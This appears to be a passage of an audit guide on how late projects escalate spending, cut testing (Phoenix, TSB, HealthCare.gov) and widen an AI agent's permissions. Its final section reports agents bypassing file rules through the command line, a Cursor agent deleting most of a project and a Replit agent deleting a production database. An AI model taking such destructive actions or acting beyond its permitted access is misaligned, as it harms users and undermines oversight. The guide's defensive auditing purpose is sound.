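The survey's instructions produced part of these differences, so they are weaker evidence that escalation is harmful than they appear. One group of auditors had to choose a troubled project and the other had to choose a smooth one, so the smooth projects were bound to do better. To learn whether continuing was a mistake, a researcher would have to compare troubled projects that continued with troubled projects that stopped, and the survey didn't include a group that stopped. Nearly a quarter of the escalated projects also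 succeeded, although some may have done so only because someone eventually redirected them.

Keil and colleagues then tested how well each theory distinguished the two groups. For each theory, they built a statistical model that also accounted for project size, and checked it on projects they had held back. The table gives the results. An odds ratio shows how much higher the odds of escalation were when a factor was present.

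| Theory | Main factor measured | Odds ratio | Escalated projects identified | Comparison projects identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Stopping would make the decision maker look bad | 3.6 | 87% | 43% |
| Prospect theory | Past spending as a reason to continue | 4.2 | 83% | 38% |
| Agency theory | Decision maker hid or softened bad news | 7.3 | 68% | 60% |
| Completion effect | "Too far to quit" or "so close to the end" | 21.3 | 72% | 81% |

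An odds ratio of 21 means that the odds of escalation are 21 times as high, not the probability. If a project without the factor had even odds of being in the escalated group, or 50%, a similar project with it would have odds of 21 to 1, or about 95%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 54.

The completion effect model was the best classifier because it did well on both escalated and non-escalated projects. The self-justification model had the same overall accuracy, 75%, but only because it labelled most projects as escalated. If 35 of 100 projects escalate, the completion model would correctly flag about 25 of them and wrongly flag about 12 others, so two thirds of its warnings would be right. However, its 81% accuracy on non-escalated projects is based on only 21 projects.

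The completion questions may identify projects in trouble rather than projects that ought to stop, because nobody has to argue that a project is "too close to the end" to stop if it is going well. The question about past spending has the same problem and separated the groups less well, so the completion effect may still be the more important of the two. But the auditors had difficulty telling them apart. Keil and colleagues dropped a second sunk-cost question, about having "too much invested to quit", because its answers followed the completion answers so closely.

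Another limitation is that the data come from auditors, who picked the projects, usually knew how each had ended, and had to infer what decision makers were thinking. Knowing that a project failed may lead an auditor to remember its manager as evasive. Keil and colleagues partly answer this by noting that several factors did not differ between the groups, so the auditors weren't attributing every fault to the troubled projects. The estimate of how common escalation is could be too high, because companies may send auditors to their worst projects, or too low, because companies that employ such auditors may manage projects better than most.

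### When continuing is worth the money

Keil and colleagues accept that escalation is sometimes justified, and cite a 1999 paper by Keil and Flatto that reinterprets it using options theory. In finance, an option is a right to buy something later without an obligation to do so. A small payment on a doubtful project can work in the same way, because it lets the board wait for better information before deciding whether to pay for the rest. *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, by Desai and Chulkov, also models rational and irrational escalation separately.

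In the retailer's earlier choice, finishing the agent cost £0.5 million for a 20% chance of £2 million, an expected loss of £0.1 million. Now suppose that the first £50,000 of this pays for a six-week trial that will show reliably whether the agent can succeed. The board would pay the other £450,000 only after a good result. In millions of pounds, the expected value is now

$$0.2 \times (2 - 0.45) - 0.05 = 0.26$$

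Paying for the trial is therefore worth about £260,000 on average, although there is an 80% chance the board will spend the £50,000 and then cancel. An auditor who saw only the cancellation might well describe the trial as escalation of commitment.

This value depends on the board being willing to stop. If the board would finish the agent whatever the trial found, the expected value goes back to a loss of £0.1 million. A real trial would also be less reliable than this one, and so worth less.

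Being close to completion can also be a good reason to continue, because the remaining cost may be small. If £50,000 would finish a system that will save £200,000, the company should finish it even if it has already wasted millions. The completion effect is a problem when people want to finish more than the remaining cost and expected benefit justify, or when the end is further away than they think.

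### Waiting for the next model

The argument that a better version will soon fix the problem is stronger for AI agents than for ordinary software. A payroll system improves mainly when somebody works on it, but the retailer's agent could improve without any work by the retailer's team if the supplier releases a better model. Models have improved so quickly that a task beyond their abilities can become routine within months.

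Whether this helps the retailer depends on why its agent fails. Suppose the agent settled 450 of 1,000 pilot conversations, and the team sorts the other 550 by cause. The model misunderstood the customer or the refund policy in 180, information in the order system was missing or outdated in 220, and company rules required a person to decide in 150. A perfect model would settle the first 180 and bring the total to 630, or 63%, which is still below the 70% target.

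If the model had caused 300 of the failures, waiting would be more promising. The next version would have to resolve 250 of them to reach the target, which would be difficult but possible. The team would also have to check that the new model was reliable, since Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement in consistency across releases.

The argument also supports delaying the launch. If the retailer needs the next model to handle refunds properly, the current model isn't ready to handle them on 1 October. A director who cites the next model to defend that date would have customers use the agent before the fix arrives.

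Waiting is therefore reasonable when the team has traced the failures to the model, the cost of waiting is modest, and the unready agent can't do much harm in the meantime. The board also needs to decide beforehand what would count as failure. For example, it could agree that the team will test the best model available on 31 January using the same 1,000 conversations, and that the original plan will end if the agent settles fewer than 65% of them or fails the refund tests. Keil and colleagues recommend setting such trigger points at the start of a project.

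A company that stops projects at the first sign of trouble will cancel some that would have succeeded, but waiting for overwhelming evidence means paying for some hopeless ones. Either policy can be sensible, depending on which mistake would be worse.

Without a threshold, the argument can survive any result. Suppose a new model arrives in December and the agent settles 52%. The director can say that the one after it will be good enough, and can say so again in March. Each disappointment ought to reduce the director's confidence, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is the main obstacle. If it is, each new release has a 60% chance of reaching the target, and if it isn't, the chance is 5%. After one release misses, the probability that the model is the main obstacle falls to

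$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

After a second miss it is about 15%. These starting figures are invented, and other choices would be reasonable. But a director whose confidence hasn't dropped after two misses is no longer treating the argument as a prediction.

### Signs to look for at the retailer

An auditor can't observe whether the project director feels a need to justify themselves, but can read the board minutes, monthly reports and budget requests. The table lists what those records might contain.

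| What to examine | Suggests reasonable persistence | Suggests stubborn continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for continuing | The minutes compare remaining costs with expected savings | The minutes mention the £1.5 million already spent, or how close the launch is |
| Stopping condition | The board wrote one down before the latest pilot results | Nobody can name a result that would end the project |
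| The 70% target | The board lowered it openly and recalculated the savings | The director stopped reporting it and now reports customer satisfaction |
| Estimates of remaining work | Ten weeks in July, two in September | Six weeks in July, nine in September |
| Next payment | It buys a test that could change the decision | It buys another month of the same pilot |
| Reviewer | Someone who had no part in the January approval | The director and the chief executive |

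Some of these signs have innocent explanations. An estimate can grow because the team discovered a problem in the payment system, and a new measure can be better than the old one. A missing stopping condition is probably the strongest sign of stubborn continuation, because a team that is willing to stop can easily write one down. But many organisations never write one for any project, so the auditor should also ask the board to set one now and see whether the board agrees.

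A project can be worth continuing even when the board's reasons for continuing it are bad. Suppose the retailer's minutes contain every warning sign in the table, but the auditor calculates that finishing the agent at its present 45% would cost £150,000 and save £20,000 a month. The agent would repay that cost in seven and a half months, so the board may be right to continue. If the agent saved only £3,000 a month, repayment would take more than four years, and the company would probably have replaced it by then. The auditor should therefore do this calculation as well as look for the signs, using a forecast of the remaining cost from someone outside the team.

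### Why continued spending need not mean fewer checks

Continuing the retailer's project could lead to better testing, because the team can finish its nine weeks of checks if the board pays for the project until November and moves the launch. Escalation research offers little evidence on whether organisations use extra time and money this way, because it mostly measures whether they keep investing. Staw's participants divided a budget between two divisions. Keil and colleagues asked whether projects kept receiving resources and how they turned out, but not whether anyone had dropped a test, widened access or reduced monitoring.

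The survey's figures count somewhat against the prediction's third link, that the date or the budget stays fixed. Of the escalated projects, 91% ran late and 82% went over budget, so in most of them both the date and the budget eventually slipped. Teams may still have taken shortcuts along the way. A project that finished a year late may have had four launch dates, and its team may have treated each one as final until the last week, but the survey recorded only the total delay.

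Continuing leads to shortcuts more directly if the retailer keeps the 1 October date, because the team has to skip some checks unless it cuts features or finds a way to work faster. A fixed budget could have a similar effect even if the date can move, because testers and reviewers cost money.

The other route is through prospect theory, which suggests that someone who sees both options as losses may prefer the gamble. For the director, a delay means certain embarrassment, while launching without the checks might go well or might lead to something much worse, such as thousands of wrong refunds. This is plausible, but it extends a theory about financial choices to a decision about safety. One study in the later review that Sleesman describes does concern safety, but the English hospital in that study continued existing unsafe practices for more than a decade, whereas the retailer's director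 would be removing planned protections to finish on time. Staw's participants had no such option, since they could only move money between two divisions.

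## Checking whether testing has been cut to meet a date

A team that is short of time can work faster or do less. The retailer's testers could finish nine weeks of checks in seven by concentrating harder, without dropping any. But if they replay each refund request once instead of five times, they are skipping planned checks, which is a safety shortcut unless the risk those checks covered has also gone. Most research on time pressure in software measures speed and quality, and less of it records which checks a team dropped.

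### What time pressure does to software work

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) searched more than 5,400 sources and reviewed 102 papers. In most of the high-quality studies, people under pressure got more done per hour but produced worse work. The pressure usually came from estimation errors, which fits the first link of the prediction. It appeared most often during testing, because testing comes just before release and delays in every earlier stage reduce the time left for it.

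The evidence that pressure lowers quality is weaker than a count of papers suggests. Kuutila and colleagues counted nine papers as pointing to lower quality under pressure and three as pointing to higher quality, but they included results that chance could easily explain. One of the nine, a study of highly rated software organisations, had a p-value of 0.4, which means a result at least that strong would turn up about 40% of the time even if pressure had no effect. At another company, Hale and colleagues didn't find significantly more defects in projects with rushed schedules.

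In 2009 Nan and Harter published one of the better field studies, covering 66 projects. The measure of schedule pressure in their work was

$$\frac{\text{estimated time} - \text{time agreed with the customer}}{\text{estimated time}}$$

By this formula, the pressure on the retailer's remaining checks is $(9-4)/9$, or 56%. After controlling for each project's size, complexity, quality and process maturity, Nan and Harter found that schedule pressure was associated with shorter projects and less effort. Moderate budget pressure was associated with faster and cheaper projects, but heavy budget pressure was associated with slower and more expensive ones.

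Projects under more schedule pressure also had more defects for their size (correlation 0.51), while those under more budget pressure had fewer (−0.51). Neither correlation is adjusted for other differences between the projects, so the second is not good evidence that a tight budget improves software.

In an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen, students who tested software by hand under a time limit each found fewer defects, but more per hour. By pooling the results of several hurried testers, a company could have found about the same number of defects with 59% less effort, or 71% more defects with the same effort. This is probably the best case for time pressure in testing, but it depends on adding testers. If a late project has only one tester and halves their time, they will find fewer defects.

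In an experiment on writing database queries, people given less time worked no faster and got fewer queries right. At a telecoms company, investigators named time pressure as the root cause of 40% of defects. The share was 70% for defects in algorithms and 17% for missing or wrong functions.

Verner and colleagues provide the closest evidence for the prediction's fourth link, that teams cut checks to meet a date. In six of the eight failed projects they studied, an aggressive delivery date led the team to omit quality assurance. In a separate survey of 226 software practitioners, time pressure was the most commonly cited obstacle to reviewing software, at 75%. Time pressure may weaken the second link, though, because in an experiment by Lee and colleagues, people were less willing to continue a troubled software project when time pressure was high.

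### Austin's case for deadlines that people may miss

Robert Austin's 2001 paper *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* models why a developer might skip work without being told to. Austin assumes that developers care about quality but also fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. A developer who discovers partway through a task that it is harder than expected can do it properly and be late, or take a shortcut and be on time. The manager sees a missed date at once, but may not discover a shortcut for months.

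A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose a shortcut costs a developer 4 points of discomfort. Missing a deadline costs 10 points multiplied by the share of colleagues who met theirs, because lateness looks worse when everybody else is on time. If $m$ is the share of colleagues who are late, a developer who is running late takes the shortcut when

$$10 \times (1 - m) > 4$$

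Suppose the manager sets a comfortable deadline that only 20% of tasks would overrun. If the other developers with late tasks admit it, a developer who is late would lose 8 points by admitting it too, and so prefers the shortcut. The others reason the same way, so 20% of tasks get a shortcut. With a tighter deadline that 50% of tasks would overrun, the loss is 5 points, and half of the tasks get a shortcut. If 70% would overrun, the loss is only 3 points, and nobody needs to take a shortcut.

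Austin's paper, as Kuutila and colleagues summarise it, recommends setting aggressive deadlines that people are allowed to miss and keeping them separate from the estimates used for planning. It also concludes that adding slack does not necessarily minimise costs. In the example, moving from the 50% deadline to the 20% one reduces shortcuts but doesn't end them, because the few developers who are still late stand out more.

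The same 70% deadline can produce no shortcuts or a great many, depending on whether people believe that lateness is acceptable. If everyone expects their colleagues to take shortcuts and finish on time, lateness carries the full 10-point penalty, and 70% of tasks get a shortcut. Some field evidence also favours slack. Staudenmayer and colleagues studied a large software company that added unallocated buffer periods to its schedule, and the teams with buffers were better at meeting release dates.

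The retailer's launch date does not meet Austin's condition. The chief executive has announced 1 October to investors, so a delay would be conspicuous, and the project director has no equally late colleagues to make it less noticeable. The model also concerns developers who hide shortcuts from a manager, whereas in the Canadian government's Phoenix project the managers made the cuts themselves.

### The Phoenix pay system

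In 2009 Canada's government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. The Treasury Board, which controls government spending, approved 155 million Canadian dollars to build and implement new software, later named Phoenix. In spring 2012, after the planning phase, the contractor IBM said this would cost $274 million.

According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the executives running Phoenix worked with IBM to shrink the project to fit its original budget. The responsible department did not consider asking for more money. The executives removed or postponed more than 100 pay functions, decided not to test some others, and assigned fewer people to the work. They also planned to move departments to Phoenix in two waves, and shortened the gap between the waves from seven months to two, which left much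 less time to learn from the first.

Dropping a function to meet a date can be legitimate if doing so also removes the risk. One of the functions removed from Phoenix processed requests for retroactive pay, such as extra pay for someone who had temporarily covered for a superior. The government still owed its employees that money, so they could still be paid wrongly or late even though there was no longer a function to test.

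The department had listed 984 functions that its pay advisers needed at launch. The auditors checked 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. Of the remaining 81, about 16 (20%) had failed the department's own tests, and nobody retested them. So about 46 of the 111 (41%) were missing or had failed their last test. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 984 functions were missing or had failed.

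The department never tested Phoenix as a whole system and did not complete the final round of testing by pay advisers. Six departments were asked to take part in that round. The four that the auditors spoke to said the criteria for passing or failing a test were unclear, and without clear criteria a team can record almost any result as a pass.

A pilot with one department was meant to show whether Phoenix worked in a real setting while the old system continued to pay people. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable, though these problems were also good evidence that it needed a pilot. Rescheduling it would have delayed the launch, so they went ahead without one. The department responsible for Phoenix did not assess the effects of cancelling the pilot.

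Phoenix went live for 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016 and for the other 67 on 21 April. The department knew of high security risks, including unauthorised access to information, that it did not expect to fix until December. An outside company had reviewed Phoenix's readiness before testing had finished, and had interviewed only project staff, from a list that the executives had approved. The executives then told their deputy minister that everything was ready.

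Most of the chain is unusually well documented in this case. The plan fell far short on cost, but the department continued with the same budget. The executives then removed tests to save money and cancelled the pilot to meet the date. The auditors read the emails of ten senior executives, including the three in charge, so they did not have to rely on people's memories.

The fifth link, from missing checks to harm, is harder to measure. By April 2017, 51% of employees had errors in their pay. The Auditor General of Canada attributes some of these to the decision to remove functions such as retroactive pay. But the government had also moved much of its pay work to a new centre where many advisers were inexperienced. Each adviser could handle about 150 employees' files instead of the planned 200, and a backlog was growing before Phoenix launched. More software testing would not have trained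 those advisers, although the pilot might have shown that they were struggling.

### TSB's move to a new banking system

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it onto a version of its own platform by the end of 2017. Two UK regulators later fined TSB over the move. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes a plan made by working backwards from the deadline.

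In September 2017 TSB accepted that it would miss its November launch date. Nine days later, almost a month before it finished its new plan, it announced that it would launch in the first quarter of 2018. An outside consultancy had projected from five months of results that even a reduced set of user acceptance tests, which check that a system does what its users need, would take until the end of February. TSB planned to complete nearly all of a slightly larger set by the end of December, but the tests didn't finish until April.

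The new plan included a separate phase of *regression testing*, which reruns tests that have already passed to check that later changes haven't broken anything. TSB ran out of time for this phase, though it did some similar checks during other tests. In April, about two weeks before the launch, executives also asked the bank's independent risk team to end its oversight of the project, partly so that it wouldn't distract people from preparing.

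The most important test was of TSB's two new data centres, which were supposed to share the work of online and mobile banking. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy load, and on 28 February a testing committee initially decided to keep that plan. TSB then accepted a counter-proposal from Sabis, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, to test only one. Testing both would have interrupted live services, including cash machines for about three to four hours. TSB assumed that the two centres were identical, and that if one could carry the load, two certainly could.

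TSB's two data centres were not set up correctly. After the launch on 22 April 2018, a customer could log in through one and have the next request sent to the other, which had no record of the session. Many customers could not use online or mobile banking. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) concludes that the full test would probably have found the problem, while the Prudential Regulation Authority says only that TSB lost an opportunity to find some of the faults. By April 2019, TSB had received 225,492 complaints about the failed move and paid £32.7 million in redress.

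TSB fits the prediction less clearly than Phoenix does. The bank dropped its regression testing phase because the project was late, but it is hard to trace a particular fault to that decision. Leaving the second data centre out of testing probably did let a serious fault through, but the stated reason for that was keeping live services running, not meeting the date. An auditor who finds a missing test on a late project should therefore ask why it is missing before blaming the deadline.

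Lateness may still have contributed. TSB had no separate copy of the full system to run such tests on. It had promised to get one before launch, but put this off because the rehearsals added to the new plan were using the equipment. With a copy, the bank could have tested both data centres without affecting any cash machines.

### Who knew about TSB's testing

TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate, then disputed parts of its report, including how many defects remained at launch. Tech Monitor's *TSB’s Slaughter and May Report* says the investigators counted 5,359 open defects on 10 April, 840 of them in the two most serious categories, and 4,424 when the system went live. TSB's own analysis produced a similar total of 4,396, but the bank said only 98 were relevant to the migration. Slaughter and May replied that TSB had wrongly excluded several major categories.

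The two sides agreed almost exactly on the total number of defects, but one side counted about 45 times as many relevant defects as the other. Some exclusions may have been reasonable, since the investigators' definition of a defect included requests for missing functions. A board told only that 98 defects remain cannot judge the exclusions without knowing how many defects the team started with and who decided to exclude the rest.

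The board said in its defence that the evidence it saw had indicated that the bank was ready. TSB (2019) lists nine successful dress rehearsals and earlier partial launches, a trial with more than 1,600 employees, and written assurances from executives and suppliers. It blames much of the disruption on data centres that suppliers had configured inconsistently, although the specification called for them to be identical. Slaughter and May thought the live trials had been too small to show what would happen with every customer on the system, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*. The number of employees in the trial was equal to about 0.03% of TSB's customer base.

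Paul Pester, TSB's former chief executive, blamed Sabadell and Sabis. *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019) reports his claim that the decision to test only one data centre was kept from the board. The regulators' findings partly support this. TSB staff made the decision informally and did not document it or report it upwards. They saw it as a technical matter and did not recognise the risk. But they had accepted the proposal, so Sabis was not solely responsible. The board also knew that the separate regression phase had not taken place, and did not specifically challenge this.

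A missing test can be in the records and still be easy to overlook. The final test report mentioned that the tests had used only one data centre, but presented this as a reason to expect even better performance after launch. The report was 65 pages long and arrived the afternoon before the board met. Executives relied on a two-page summary that did not explicitly mention the limitation.

Some of the dispute may never be settled. City AM's *TSB’s IT boss ‘kept board in dark’ ahead of tech meltdown* reports that Sabadell declined to give documents to the investigators. TSB settled with both regulators in return for a 30% reduction in its fines, so no court tested the regulators' findings.

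### Why disasters cannot give the odds

Inquiries like those into Phoenix and TSB leave out the late projects that cut their testing and worked anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 late projects cut their testing and 600 did not, and that 5% of the first group (20 projects) and 2% of the second (12 projects) end in disaster. Someone who reads the inquiries into all 32 disasters will find that 20 of the projects, or 62.5%, had cut their testing, but won't learn about the 380 that cut it and avoided disaster.

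The 62.5% figure also cannot show that cutting tests is dangerous. If 62.5% of all late projects cut their testing and this had no effect on whether they failed, inquiries into failed projects would find the same share. To learn whether the cuts matter, a researcher would need to know how common they are among late projects that did not fail.

Hindsight adds to the problem, because investigators know which component failed and can look for the test that would have caught it. Every launch leaves something untested, and before the failure it may have been far from obvious which missing test would matter.

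Field studies such as Nan and Harter's avoid some of this because they include ordinary projects. In another field study, of software teams spread across several locations, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the greatest time pressure than at the least. These studies support a link between pressure and defects, but most do not record whether teams dropped planned tests. Together with the inquiries, they make the last two links plausible, but they do not provide a probability that an auditor could apply to the retailer.

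### How many test runs an agent needs

An AI agent needs more repeated testing than most ordinary software because, as Rabanser and colleagues found, it may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Even an agent that has passed every test may still fail, and a short calculation can estimate how high its failure rate might be.

Suppose the agent fails a proportion $p$ of tasks, and the team runs $n$ independent tests. The chance that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, one looks for the $p$ at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

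$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

When $p$ is small, taking logarithms gives $p \approx -\ln(0.05)/n \approx 3/n$. This is the *rule of three*. If there are no failures in $n$ runs, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

The table applies the rule to an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Upper limit on failures a day |
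|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts. An agent that passed 50 runs might fail only once a month, but the team would have no statistical basis for saying so. Fifty successful demonstrations can look convincing in a board meeting even though they are compatible with hundreds of wrong answers a day.

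The rule assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. The retailer's 200 test requests come from its past records, so they may include few from customers who paid with two cards and none from people trying to trick an agent. Suppose the tests represent 90% of real requests well, and the agent fails on 10% of the rest. That would cause $10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 100$ failures a day, even if the agent never failed on the kinds of request in the test set. Running the same 200 requests more often would not reveal these failures.

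The runs also need to be independent. The retailer planned to replay 200 requests five times each, for 1,000 runs. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same request, the repeats add nothing, and a perfect record limits the failure rate to 1.5% instead of 0.3%. If the runs are fully independent, all 1,000 count. The effective number is probably somewhere between 200 and 1,000, since Sediqin and colleagues found that some tasks changed score bands across identical runs and others did not.

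From this we can estimate what the retailer's team would lose by running each request only once. Suppose the agent gets one of the 200 requests wrong one time in five. A single run has a 20% chance of exposing the problem, and five runs raise that to $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. If that request makes up one in 200 of the 10,000 daily tasks, the agent will receive it 50 times a day and get it wrong about ten times.

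Cutting a test from 1,000 conversations to 200 may save little of the time the team needs. A computer can replay 1,000 conversations overnight, so most of the time goes on judging whether the agent did the right thing. At three minutes each, one person would need 50 hours to judge 1,000 conversations and 10 hours to judge 200. The cut would therefore save about one week of one person's work, when the team is five weeks short. Findings about hurried human testers may apply more to choosing test cases and judging answers than to running the tests.

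The rule of three applies only when no test fails. One failure in 300 runs raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Correcting the agent's instructions and rerunning only the failed case does not restore the 1% limit, because the new wording may have changed how the agent handles the other 299. The team needs to rerun all 300, which is the kind of regression testing that TSB ran out of time for.

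### Signs in the test records

An auditor can compare the retailer's test plan from before the project fell behind with the log of tests the team ran. Every planned test should have ended in a pass, a recorded failure or a documented decision to drop it. The auditor needs this comparison because they are unlikely to find an email telling the team to test less.

Failed tests that were never rerun are the easiest sign to find, and Phoenix had many of them. A team sometimes has a good reason to launch with a known failure, such as one that affects only the formatting of a receipt, but the log should then name the person who accepted the risk. A case that failed in August and is missing from the September log is more worrying, because removing it raises the pass rate without any change to the agent.

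Changing severity labels can produce the same false improvement. Suppose the retailer may not launch with any critical defects open, and in the last two weeks the team relabels 12 of its 15 critical defects as minor. Teams normally review defects before a launch, and this one may have learned that the 12 were less serious than it thought. The auditor can ask what new evidence justified each change, and have someone outside the project rate the 12 defects from their descriptions without seeing either label. If that person rates most of them as critical, the deadline is a likely explanation for the relabelling.

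An auditor should also check whether pass marks were lowered. Tech Monitor reports that TSB lowered the performance target for its internet banking after the system missed the original target in tests. A lower target could be right if the first one assumed far more customers than would ever log in at once. An auditor should look for a calculation showing this and check whether anyone had questioned the target before the system missed it.

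Cancelled or shortened pilots are easier to spot, but the auditor needs to know why they were cut. A team might cancel a pilot because an earlier one had already answered the question. If the reason recorded in the minutes is that the system was too unstable for the pilot, or that there was no time to reschedule it, that is also a reason against a full launch. The auditor should also look for pilots that went ahead but tested much less than planned. A four-week trial with 500 customers could become a three-day trial with 20 employees and still appear as "pilot completed" in a report to the board.

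Test dates can show that stages meant to follow one another ran at the same time. At TSB, load testing began before functional testing had finished, and some load tests failed because the functions they needed were incomplete. The bank had to repeat those tests, which left less time. Some overlap is normal, but a result from before a major change may no longer apply to the system that customers will use.

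For an agent, that change may be a new model. The auditor should compare the model version, instructions and tools in the test log with those the retailer plans to launch. If the team tested in August and switched models in September, it has no test runs on the agent customers will use. The team can still use the old results to choose test cases, but not to set a limit on the new agent's failure rate. Fifty new runs would quickly reveal a serious deterioration, but the team would need 300 without a failure to claim the 1% limit again.

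## Checking whether an agent's permissions are slipping

A clean test record applies only to the access the agent had during the tests. Suppose the retailer tests its agent on an account that can refund at most £100, then launches it with a senior clerk's login that can refund £1,000. Even if the agent's error rate stays the same, each mistake can now cost ten times as much. An auditor therefore has to check permissions separately from test results.

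### How an agent gets access

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's. Coding agents usually run commands on a programmer's computer with the programmer's own privileges. This takes no setup, but most people can open far more than any one task requires. The alternative is a *service account*, such as the retailer's restricted account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Someone has to work out what access the agent needs, but the logs then record its actions separately from everyone else's.

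Within the limits set by the account, the agent's software may show an *approval prompt*, which asks a person to allow or refuse an action before it happens. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products on the market and found these prompts in 15. Many products also let the user approve a whole type of action for the rest of the session or permanently, which can cover much more than the user had in mind. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in one file. The prompt includes an option to stop asking about that editing command, even though the command could change many other files.

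Automatic modes remove most or all of the permission prompts. In some, a second AI model reviews each action and blocks the ones that look dangerous, while others have no review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting with no review in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and calls it unsafe in most situations. Staff may call both kinds "auto", so an auditor should ask what, if anything, checks the agent's actions.

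Default settings also differed among the six coding products that Zhong and colleagues compared. Three let the agent change a project's files without asking, and one of those, Cursor, also let it change files elsewhere on the computer.

A permission rule also fails if the agent can get the same result another way. In 77 of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, rules covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the general command line, so an agent could use the command line to open files that the rules were meant to block. The retailer would have the same problem if it capped refunds at £100 but let the agent issue £500 of store credit.

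### How access widens before a deadline

The table shows how the retailer's agent could gain broad access in the four weeks before launch without anyone deciding to grant it. The details are invented.

| Date | What blocks the agent | Narrow fix | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | It can't see orders from customers who checked out as guests | Look-up by order number and postcode, ready in two weeks | Lets it read every order |
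| 14 September | It can't refund an order paid for with two cards | A permission for split refunds, ready in three weeks | Gives it a senior clerk's login |
| 21 September | Clerks can't keep up with refunds over £100 | More clerks, or fewer types of refund | Raises the approval threshold to £250 |
| 28 September | Prompts about address changes delay customers | A review of which changes are safe | Selects "always allow" |

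Each change solves a real problem and probably raises the share of conversations the agent settles. The board may therefore see the pilot improving while the agent becomes more dangerous.

The changes are also more dangerous together. After 14 September, the payment system will accept refunds of up to £1,000, and only the agent's instructions require it to ask a clerk first. By the end of the month, someone who tricks the agent could find a stranger's order, redirect the delivery and collect a large refund. The senior clerk's login makes this harder to investigate, because the records will show the clerk's name.

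Widening an agent's access can be legitimate. This agent has to serve guest customers, so it needs some way to find their orders, and the original permission was too narrow. The safety shortcut was to give it access to every order when it needed only those that matched a number and postcode.

Zhong and colleagues found that permissions tight enough to block legitimate work push users to switch off protection altogether. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Some products run commands in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area with limited access to the rest of the computer. Sandboxes sometimes stopped people from running their own tests, and repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox made users inclined to disable it. This can happen without a deadline, but a deadline makes people much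 less willing to wait two weeks for a narrow fix to the permissions.

Once an agent's access widens, it tends to stay wide. Wang and colleagues argue that "always allow" clicks and session-wide approvals only expand what an agent can do, because products have no systematic way to shrink it again. They link the deletion of a production database by an agent from the software company Replit to overly broad access of this kind. Theirs is a position paper, and its claim that access only expands is a little strong, since Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents let users change their permissions later. Somebody still has to remember to do it, though. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), an executive at the security company Illumio says organisations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

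Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. Claude Code's automatic mode now suspends such broad rules while it is running, so a product can be designed to narrow access as well as widen it.

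### HealthCare.gov's unfinished security assessment

HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, opened on 1 October 2013 before its builders had finished checking its security. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) ran the project. Before CMS could use a system, a senior official had to accept responsibility for its risks by signing an *authorisation to operate*. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), which oversees the US health department, explains that CMS's chief information officer normally signed these authorisations, which lasted one to three years.

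GAO's *Healthcare.Gov* (2014), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes a first attempt at authorisation on 3 September, when the chief information officer authorised two parts of the system although two high-risk security findings were still open. Under CMS's own guide, it should have refused. CMS later made a legitimate cut by taking both parts offline, because it could not fix the problems before the launch.

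The rest of the system was not ready either, and CMS's security contractor had been unable to test all the system's protections in one complete version. On 24 September the chief information security officer, Teresa Fryer, raised concerns about the missing tests. She told the House Oversight Committee that she had recommended refusing authorisation. The committee's majority opposed the health insurance law, but the inspector general also records her concerns. In a 27 September memo quoted by CBS News, two officials told the head of CMS, Marilyn Tavenner, that the security assessment was "only partly completed".

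Tavenner signed the authorisation that day. She, the chief information officer and the chief operating officer had agreed that someone more senior than the chief information officer should take responsibility. The document allowed the system to run for six months, provided that CMS followed a plan to reduce the risks, completed more security tests and monitored the system continuously. It also required a full assessment within 60 to 90 days of launch.

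CMS tested the part that handled eligibility and enrolment in December, on schedule. It did not test the other two main parts, which were unfinished and not yet online. On 12 March 2014 the chief information officer signed a full one-year authorisation.

The launch was still a safety shortcut, because people entered their income and other personal details before CMS had finished the tests meant to protect them. But a named person signed off on the decision, which had conditions and an end date. The retailer's use of a senior clerk's login has no such sign-off, conditions or end date, so nobody will have to reconsider it in six months.

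The law required insurance cover to begin by 1 January 2014. It did not set the October launch date, though some staff and contractors thought it did. The inspector general found no sign that CMS's leaders had seriously discussed a delay.

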